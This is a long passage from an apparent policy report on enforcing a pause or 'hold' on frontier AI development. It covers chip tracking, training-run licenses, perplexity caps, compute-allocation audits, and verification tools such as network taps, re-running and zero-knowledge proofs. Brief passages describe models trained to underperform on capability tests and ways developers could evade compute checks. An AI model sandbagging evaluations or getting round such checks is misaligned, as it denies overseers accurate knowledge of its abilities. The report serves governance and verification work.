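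Consumer devices are a more distant worry. Matching the raw speed of 10,000 H100s would take 30,000 to 100,000 home computers, and more in practice, because home connections are slow and the machines have little memory. A developer could hardly recruit that many people in secret. But if algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, 30 to 100 computers might be enough to do the same work after three years.

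### Chips at home

The new controls mainly target foreign buyers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the license requirement for the five additional countries, as long as the seller reports the shipment, and Nvidia's location tool is compulsory only for cloud companies outside the United States. A developer that buys chips in Texas and keeps them there exports nothing, so export law doesn't let the government control how many it has. A hold has to cover chips kept in the United States above all, because the leading American developers own so many of them.

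The United States briefly had the beginnings of a domestic register. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, and cloud companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes this as evidence that such reporting is practical, though nobody tested whether a company with something to hide would report accurately.

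Finding the chips of the big domestic developers should be the easiest part of tracking chips, because their facilities are too large to overlook. SpaceXAI, for example, expected to have 1.44 million AI chips in operation by the end of 2026 and was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to run them (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). A merged project would know where its chips were because it owned them, but a law requiring large data centers to register and admit inspectors would give the government almost the same information.

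## Licensing training runs

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get permission before a large training run, though both can act against a finished model. In November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for limits that would apply earlier.

### From application to expiry

A developer that wants to start a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP during a hold would submit an application describing the planned compute, the chips and their location, the training methods, any existing model the run builds on, and what the company will do with the resulting model.

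The developer would also have to show that the new model will stay below the ceiling, which is difficult because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers can forecast part of the answer by training a series of small models, measuring how well each one predicts text, and extending the curve to the size they have planned. Kaplan considers this a good use of that measure. But the forecast doesn't show which dangerous skills the model will have, so the authority would also want test results from the developer's previous model and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. AI Futures Project thinks companies might need explicit plans for a run that turns out more capable than expected.

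The authority then approves the run, refuses it, or approves a smaller one. The law has to say what happens if officials miss their deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed office will let runs through unexamined. If it counts as refusal, officials can stop a company by ignoring its application. A system that holds runs until they are approved needs the second rule, and the company then needs a quick appeal to a court.

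The license also has to regulate the run after it starts. Inspectors could test the model at agreed points and pause training if it is too capable, as they could under MIRI's agreement. They would have to work quickly, because if 100,000 H100s need a month for the whole run, the first tenth takes only three days. Early tests will also miss the gains from later reinforcement learning, so the authority would do better to license each substantial round of post-training separately.

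A license should expire when the developer has used the approved FLOP or after a few months, whichever comes first. Otherwise developers would collect licenses under today's limit and use them after the authority had tightened it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer who waits a year to use a license for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP will be able to train a model that would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. The conditions on copying the model, running it and training it further have to last as long as the weights exist, because the model outlasts the license.

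Someone must also be able to lower the limit quickly as algorithms improve, and legislatures are too slow to do this. They can instead write the purpose of the limit into law and let an agency choose the number, much as the EU AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission change its compute threshold without new legislation.

### Why a release license comes too late

A regulator who licenses releases lets a company train any model it likes and then decides whether the public may have it. Drug regulators approve medicines for sale in much the same way. That works because a drug in a warehouse harms nobody, whereas a model above the ceiling is dangerous before anyone releases it. Refusing a release may even encourage the developer to use the model to build a better one, since internal research becomes the only way to profit from it.

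Some proposals fall between the two kinds of license. AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before the company's own researchers could use it for this work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), the group's Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean judge such delays about as good as a cap on research compute, or slightly worse. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows progress immediately and the delay has more lasting benefits. For a hold, a delay can only be a supplement, because it postpones the use of a model above the ceiling but doesn't prevent anyone from training it.

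### What a license could limit

Training FLOP is the easiest quantity to put in a license, because the developer has to plan it in advance and inspectors can calculate it from the number of chips and the hours they run. Developers could still get around a FLOP limit by splitting one run into several, or by training on the outputs of another model. The authority also has to decide how to count operations at different precisions, because an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. Otherwise, a month of work on the same chips could count as two different amounts. Once the authority sets that rule, FLOP counts are comparable across companies, although a company with better algorithms gets more capability from the same number.

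An authority could instead limit the share of compute a company spends on capabilities research. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

Percentages are easy to compare, but companies could disguise research as service to customers. For example, an outside firm could pay to run a company's model, generate practice attempts with it, and sell them back to the company as training data. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic auditing method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that additional measures could limit the error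 to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for research might be using 21 percent.

A cap on the share of chips used for capabilities research has a more basic flaw as a way to enforce a hold, because the total number of chips keeps growing. The imaginary company in Dean and Larsen's example uses 64 percent of its chips for this research. If a cap cuts that to 15 percent but the company doubles its fleet every year, after two years it has nearly as many chips doing the research as before the cap. The authority would have to limit the number of chips as well as the percentage.

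Tested capability is the closest measure of what a hold is meant to limit, and an authority that gives every model the same tests can compare companies directly. But a test becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened with MMLU, a well-known exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting the result. An index that combines many tests, like Epoch AI's, stays useful longer because its makers can add harder ones.

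A developer could also train a model to do badly on capability tests on purpose. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model briefly on the tested task, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for attempts to hide capabilities. A harder problem is that capability tests come after at least some of the training, so the authority can use them to stop a run but not to decide whether to approve it before it starts.

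### The proposal to limit perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that developers can forecast before a run. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came, and

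perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

A model with a perplexity of 2 has, on average, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens, and lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI measures a model's loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One milestone might be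 a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

He acknowledged the weaknesses. Companies' scores are hard to compare, a score doesn't translate into a practical test of what a model can do, and it misses everything that happens after pre-training. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, because some of any text is unpredictable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out text to test on.

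Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea, proposing that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. So far the proposal is a promise that companies might make to one another, and a license would have to specify these missing details.

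Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare how fast the two companies' curves fall but not their levels. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, Kaplan objects that companies can shift the loss by changing how they train or evaluate a model. A cap on loss also has the main weakness of a cap on pre-training compute, since it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, for example, have almost the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators working inside the companies.

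OpenAI's history illustrates the same problem. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pre-training. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed almost all of OpenAI's other progress until late 2025, including the first reasoning models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. He fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued under a cap, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts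 that the result necessarily carries over to the leading companies' closed models. Those companies might also put far more effort into post-training if a cap left them no other way to improve, so the cap would probably slow progress by less than half.

Comparisons between companies are easier to fix. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64, and the second model appears to have passed Pachocki's next window. An authority can remove this difference by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing each total loss by the number of characters.

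Gaming is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one, and sometimes nobody could tell whether an unusual training method was a trick. Larsen et al. also worry about algorithms that companies discover but don't use during the limit. Others could steal these algorithms, or the companies could use them all at once when the limit ended. They still favor the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the proposal would set a standard that others could improve.

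| Measure | Known before the run? | Easiest way to game it | Comparable across companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Yes | Split the run, or learn from another model's outputs | Yes, but better algorithms get more from each FLOP |
| Share of compute spent on research | Yes, as a plan | Disguise research as customer service | Yes, but the same share is worth more to a company with more chips |
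| Tested capability | Only as a rough forecast | Train the model to underperform | Yes, with the same secret tests |
| Perplexity | Forecast fairly well | Make the model worse at predicting something useless | Only on the same text, with a score per character |

The best license would combine these measures. FLOP should determine who has to apply, since a company can't easily dispute how many chips it is using. Tested capability should determine when a run has to stop. Perplexity is most useful as a warning between those two points. If a model predicts text much better than its developer forecast, it should undergo extra tests before post-training begins. A limit on research compute would slow the algorithmic progress that gradually weakens the other limits.

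AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit risk directly, for instance to a 1 percent chance per month that a company causes an existential catastrophe. This would reward companies for making a model safer as well as for waiting. But the group admits that risk estimates are subjective, so a malicious government could use them to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute limit would treat all frontier developers alike.

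### What exists in 2026

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Unlike a licensing system, the Act does not let the Commission refuse a training run, so the developer can continue training while the Commission reads the notice. The Commission can later restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market, but the developer may keep it.

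The United States, by contrast, has the power to refuse but no published rules. An executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly did not require a license. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) considered the framework a basis for a workable system but regretted that it was not mandatory.

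The arrangement stopped being voluntary within days, when the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on July 1. Soon afterward, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said that this should not become the long-term default. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework.

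These events show that the American government can act very quickly against a large developer. However, it acted too late for a hold, because withdrawing a model from customers doesn't undo its training. Companies also need to see a standard before they can design a training run to meet it.

The White House accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary company commitments. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could become inspectors in a licensing system, but the accord sets no limit for them to enforce.

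Anthropic's proposals have grown stronger. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have been nearly useless for a hold. A license requires the developer to show that a run is acceptable, but this bill would have required the government to prove the danger, and a model slightly above the ceiling may be dangerous only because of what it helps to build next. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

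On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The plan includes a waiting period and a power to block training inside companies, so it covers more than model release, which no existing American arrangement does. Amodei also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

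Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and proposes a slowdown instead. But an agency that could block internal training could use the same power to enforce a hold by not raising the limit. Congress may not create such an agency. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

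### The legal basis in the United States

Existing laws would probably not support a licensing requirement for domestic training runs. Export law covers what American companies send or disclose to foreigners, so it gives the government some power over a company that serves foreign customers or shares controlled technology with foreign employees. But an American company training a model at home for its own use may export nothing. The Defense Production Act lets the government gather information from industry, and the Biden administration relied on it in 2023 to require reports on large training runs. The Act supports a reporting requirement much more easily than a licensing requirement.

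A president could try to interpret these laws broadly, but would have to defend that interpretation in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings leave only a narrow path for federal regulation of open-weight models. A licensing requirement for training runs would face the same doubts unless Congress passed a law authorizing it.

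Congress could almost certainly require licenses for large AI training runs under its power to regulate interstate commerce. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is a good precedent, since it forbids companies to build or operate a nuclear reactor without a license. A similar law for AI would have to name the licensing agency, define which runs need a license, and state the grounds for refusal. It would also have to authorize inspections, penalties, and changes to the compute limit.

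The most interesting challenge would come from the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Bernstein*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that encryption code was speech and that requiring a license to publish it was unconstitutional. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court reached a final decision. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build protections for speech into any system that licenses them.

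Such protections could conflict with a hold. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required quick decisions, prompt review by a court, and a censor who bore the burden of proof. Quick decisions and prompt review would improve an AI license, but the third requirement would reverse its burden of proof, because the authority would have to prove that each run was dangerous. A license for training is easier to defend than a license for release, since running chips looks more like operating a factory than like publishing. A ban on discussing or publishing better algorithms would be much harder to defend.

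Companies might also claim compensation for chips they couldn't use for training. The claim would be weak under a hold, because they could still earn money by using the same chips to serve customers.

The present arrangement gets procedure wrong, although procedure is the easiest thing to get right. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order relies on broad discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability to the courts. A licensing law with published standards and a right of appeal would take longer to set up, but a single lawsuit would be less likely to end the hold.

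### Whether licensing would drive out smaller developers

Licensing could itself lead to consolidation. Large companies can afford lawyers, safety teams and auditors, and they help write the rules. If smaller competitors gave up, only a few licensed developers would remain, even without a decision to merge them.

A license is a greater burden when the compute threshold is low. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $140 million, and a license that costs $5 million to obtain adds less than 4 percent. But the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, the equivalent run costs only about $5 million after three years, so the license roughly doubles the total cost. Many companies could then afford the chips but not the license. The authority could reduce this burden by paying for the tests and using one standard application.

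The choice of measure also affects competition. Capping research at 15 percent of a company's chips leaves 150,000 for a company with a million and 3,000 for a start-up with 20,000, which makes it very hard for the start-up to catch up unless the rule exempts companies behind the frontier. A limit in FLOP can be worse if the authority sets it below what the leading companies have already used, because they would keep their best models and nobody else could legally train a rival. A limit on tested capability avoids both problems because it allows every company to reach the same level.

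Even a badly designed license would probably leave several companies rather than one. That would be a poor substitute for a merger, because the remaining companies could still race one another, with no common management to stop them. Regulators may still welcome this outcome because they would have fewer companies to inspect.

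## Checking what data centers are used for

A developer licensed for one training run could use the same chips for a second, unapproved run. Inspectors therefore have to establish that declared work is what the developer claims, and that declared chips aren't doing any other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits each task in two. To check declared work, inspectors confirm that every model and its outputs came from the code, data and computation the developer reported. They also confirm that the model has the properties the rules require, such as a score below the ceiling on a capability test. To rule out undeclared work, they check that the reported jobs account for all the capacity of known data centers, and they track chips to make sure nobody has a hidden data center.

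Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day. It reports that 2.2 million of those hours go to serving customers and 200,000 are idle. If the chips reported as idle were training a model at 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a month, more than eight times the limit in MIRI's agreement. Inspectors would not discover the training by checking the customer work, however often they did so, because that work is genuine.

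Experts disagree about how soon anyone could verify what data centers are used for. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify today or in the near future. *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that rules on data-center computation are not yet verifiable but would be after about five years of serious effort. It deliberately assumes the worst case, in which developers can train models across many small data centers with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty must cover even secret military and intelligence work. A regulator who only has to supervise domestic companies has an easier job, and compute governance has to do that job as well as a merger would.

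### Compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 AI Futures Project proposed a system in which American companies would regularly report how they divide their compute and outside auditors would check the reports. The companies could start it on their own. Lifland thinks that almost any restriction short of switching off the chips depends on such checks, including rules that don't mention compute. For example, to enforce a delay in the internal use of new models, auditors would have to distinguish internal work from customers' work. They would also have to make sure that a model already on sale wasn't doing research that the company then used internally.

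Dean and Larsen describe a four-step procedure. First, the company logs every job in a database, with the chips and hours it used. The entry for a research job lists the person responsible, the code and the data. It also links to the AI agent that started the job and to any further jobs it launched, so that an auditor can trace a chain of automated experiments back to its origin. The entry for an inference job records the model, the account, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It includes the transcript unless the customer's contract forbids keeping one.

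The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit and classifies each job, partly with AI and partly by hand. Work that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Idle compute includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

Next, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of its error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects classified as outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category were actually used for capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96 percent of the time. If the share were 1 percent, the chance would be only 26 percent, and the auditor would still have to recognize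 the misclassification from the description.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Six companies agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord, and those auditors could do this work. Dean and Larsen would first put the figures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and then move them to documents that carry real liability, such as financial statements. A chief executive who can be punished for a false figure has a good reason to investigate the company's records.

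Their example is an imaginary company before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer inference that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else: safeguards, other research and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

If the company's fleet stayed the same size, its capabilities research would lose about 70 percent of its compute, while customers would get much more.

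Dean and Larsen don't expect the basic version to withstand determined cheating. Records can be false or incomplete, auditors may not see all the compute, work can move to another company, and staff can misclassify jobs. Some of this can happen without deliberate lying, because employees of a company that has to meet a target will tend to resolve doubtful cases in its favor. Executives may also deceive the auditors, or a group of employees may deceive the executives.

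The stronger version's error of about 6 percent would be tolerable in a slowdown, since capabilities research would still fall from 66 percent to at most 26 percent. The same error would be dangerous in a hold. If it means 6 percent of all compute, a company with a million H100s could misreport how it uses 60,000 of them, enough to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about seven weeks.

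Errors in these checks are less dangerous if they are scattered among thousands of unrelated jobs, because a large training run needs many linked chips for weeks. Inspectors could therefore start with the jobs that use the most compute, as AI Frontiers suggests, and examine whether they are capabilities research. But reinforcement learning and small experiments can also raise capability and are easier to overlook.

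### Checks for parties that do not trust each other

The disclosures rely mostly on records a company keeps about itself. An American regulator could question the company's staff and prosecute them for lying, but the Chinese government could not, so it would want evidence the company could not fabricate. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya expects that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, would not be enough. Inspectors would need evidence about individual jobs.

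Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, could help inspectors check what a data center is used for. The developer could keep the copies and give inspectors only a short digital fingerprint of each, which would let them detect any later change. Inspectors would then request the data for randomly chosen links and times and check whether the traffic fits the declared job. Chips training a model together constantly exchange updates to its parameters, while chips running a model for customers exchange much less.

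Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit taps to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. In 2025 they still listed designing suitable taps and analyzing the recorded data as unsolved problems. Cankaya has since found that less invasive ways of collecting the evidence look promising. Neither the US nor the Chinese government would readily accept a device that the other had developed alone, so Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how to develop such tools in a way that both can trust.

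Random re-running checks the declared jobs themselves. The developer commits to a log, inspectors pick some entries, and a computer that they trust repeats the work to see whether it gets the same result. If a fraction f of the entries is false and inspectors re-run n of them, then

chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If one entry in a thousand is false, re-running 3,000 entries chosen at random will find at least one false entry 95 percent of the time. The same 3,000 are enough whether the log has a million entries or a billion, so the re-runs can take very little computing power. Building a facility that both sides trust and protecting the models and customer data that enter it take more resources. Harack and colleagues outline a scheme that includes such a facility, a mutually verified data center.

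False alarms are a bigger practical problem than the computing power needed for re-runs. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so re-running an honest job may not give exactly the same result. If one in a thousand re-runs of honest jobs failed to match, 3,000 re-runs would produce about three false alarms, and a suspicious government might treat each as evidence of cheating. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, tolerates these differences by comparing compact fingerprints of a model's intermediate calculations. In its developers' tests on several types of chips, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. Random re-running of inference is therefore fairly close to practical use.

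Training is harder to repeat. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which an auditor retrains the model, and both the auditor and the developer save fingerprints of the weights along the way. If the final models differ, they can find the step where the two runs diverged by repeatedly halving the disputed interval, which takes about 20 comparisons for a run of a million steps. But the auditor needs roughly as much compute as the developer, so it could repeat only short stretches of a frontier model's training. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheater might design code or data to pass such partial checks, and researchers still need tests to detect this.

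Zero-knowledge proofs would let inspectors check a calculation without seeing the model or repeating the work. The developer first commits to a particular model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights, then produces a mathematical proof that this model generated a given answer.

These proofs used to be far too slow, but they are improving quickly. A method from 2021 needed more than eight minutes for 20 images, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best proofs for language models still took thousands of times as much computation as ordinary inference. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, reports that in August 2026 a system called Attestable reached 53 tokens a second on one H100 with a 31-billion-parameter model. Its makers had not disclosed how the proofs work, which matters because rival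 governments would want to examine a proof system before relying on it. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented another system, FlashProve, and suggested that such proofs could help verify limits on AI development. Cankaya now considers his earlier view of the technique too pessimistic.

Inspectors could also use slow proofs if they requested only a few. If a proof takes 5,000 times as much computing as the answer, and inspectors request one for every millionth answer, the proofs add only 0.5 percent to the data center's work. However, proofs about declared answers can't show whether chips that the developer called idle were really idle. To check that, inspectors would need taps, or sensors that measure power use so that they could compare it with what the declared jobs should require. Baker and colleagues consider such sensors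 feasible but unfinished.

Limiting how fast data can leave a facility, or even a single rack of chips, makes forbidden training impractical, so inspectors don't have to recognize it. For a model with a trillion parameters of one byte each, a full update is a terabyte. A rack limited to 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to send it, while chips training a model normally exchange updates within seconds. The limit would hardly affect text answers to customers, which take up only a few kilobytes each. The main weakness is that some training methods need much less communication, though researchers have so far used them only for models well below the frontier.

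Regular memory wipes could strengthen these limits. Inspectors would erase everything stored on a rack and reload only approved models, which would destroy any partly trained model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that wiping memory every few minutes would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it unless AI greatly sped up their research. Governments could use that year to build better tools. But wipes are still far too slow. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, a verified wipe of one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes on storage drives unerased. Keeping the drives outside the rack might cut the time to 43 minutes.

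Inspectors could begin with whistleblower programs and staff interviews while engineers work on the hardware. Baker and colleagues describe these methods as relatively simple, with precedents in other fields. Their effectiveness depends on how many people have to know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 50 people know and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent. With ten people it falls to 40 percent, and it could be lower still because a company planning a violation would choose them carefully.

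### Whether to verify inference or training

On December 1, 2026, David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. If governments agreed to stop training today, they would probably have to shut data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers reopen, which would make such an agreement much less costly. The dispute is over which tools to build first.

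Inference-only verification would confirm that monitored chips are only being used to run permitted models. Training verification would confirm that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) considers training verification more demanding but notes that it would allow some training to continue. *AI 2040*, the scenario that presents Plan A, recommends starting with inference verification and adding training verification later. A comment on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly suggests auditing finished models until the tools for checking training are ready.

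Inference is easier to verify mainly because inspectors can work from a short list of approved models and programs. Anything else is a violation, whatever its purpose. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed a monopoly on uranium mining to gain the same advantage. Limits on communication also help verify inference, but they would cripple permitted training along with forbidden training.

A complete stop to training would also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers could not run training experiments in monitored data centers. This would reduce what Lifland calls a "software overhang", the stock of unused algorithms that companies could apply all at once when a limit ended.

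Lui warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on inference-only verification, though she doesn't reject it. Her warning is important for a hold. Researchers can do a good deal of alignment work on finished models, such as studying their internal calculations or testing whether they deceive people. But they also need to train models, for example to test whether a new method makes a model more honest, or to plant a hidden flaw and see whether their tests detect it. If governments can verify only a complete stop to training, they will have to choose between forbidding this research and trusting developers to keep it within bounds.

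Verifying that a data center runs only inference also doesn't rule out its use for training, because inference inside a company can be part of a training program, as Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). An approved model in an inference-only data center could generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, and a hidden cluster could train on them. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control what leaves the data center as well as which model runs there. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests re-running enough outputs so that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could be used to smuggle data out.

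The order *AI 2040* recommends makes sense because tools for verifying inference would be useful for either a complete stop or a hold. A hold could then reserve most data centers for inference and confine training to a few closely inspected sites, as Plan A does. That would let governments begin before they have automatic checks on training, but they would need many more inspectors at those sites.

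Automatic checks on training may eventually follow. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that cryptographic proofs could work for training as well as inference. They point out that regulators who use training-compute thresholds currently have to rely on what developers report.

### Safety research and capabilities research

Even a perfect proof of what a chip computed would not show why the developer wanted the result or how else it could be used, because the same code, data and chips can serve different purposes. For example, training a coding agent to admit when it has failed a task makes it more honest, but also more useful for building the next model, because its supervisors waste less time on bad code. A method for understanding a model's internal calculations may expose deception or help engineers find out why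 the model is bad at mathematics.

Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities research. They would count mixed work as capabilities research and make sure that nothing left in the other category could raise capability much, so that the exact boundary matters less. But this rule would restrict much alignment research, because much of it is mixed. If a company may use only 20 percent of its compute for capabilities research, a project that makes agents both more honest and more useful has to compete for that 20 percent with projects that only make them more useful. A company that cares mostly about its products will probably drop the safety project first. A narrower definition would protect such projects, but companies could then present much of their ordinary research as safety work.

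IFP would have regulators specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies to move resources elsewhere once they cross a threshold. These activities are easier to audit than a researcher's intentions, because an auditor can see whether an AI agent is designing and launching training experiments. But the list of risky activities would need frequent revision, and automated alignment research might use the same agents.

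An authority could partly avoid classifying experiments by purpose if it limited their size and tested the resulting models. It might allow any research group to retrain an existing model for any purpose, using up to 1 percent of the compute originally used to train it, provided that the new model stayed below the ceiling. This would leave room for many alignment experiments. But a small experiment can reveal an algorithm that makes every later run more efficient. Tests of the new model would not detect this, so the authority would still have to review what the researchers had learned.

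All this would be easier in a merged project. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that a company pausing by itself can define the pause in terms of its existing teams and work, which is much simpler than agreeing on a definition with others. A merged project's managers could do the same. They could tell the reinforcement learning team to stop, let the interpretability team continue, and decide doubtful cases after talking to the people involved. If they made a mistake, they could change the boundary the next day without amending a regulation or giving a competitor grounds to complain.

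A consolidated developer would also control the systems it was checking. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes this from checking systems that another party operates, which has all the same technical difficulties and adds problems of trust. If the developer's management were honest, it would not need network taps or cryptographic proofs to find out what its own chips were doing.

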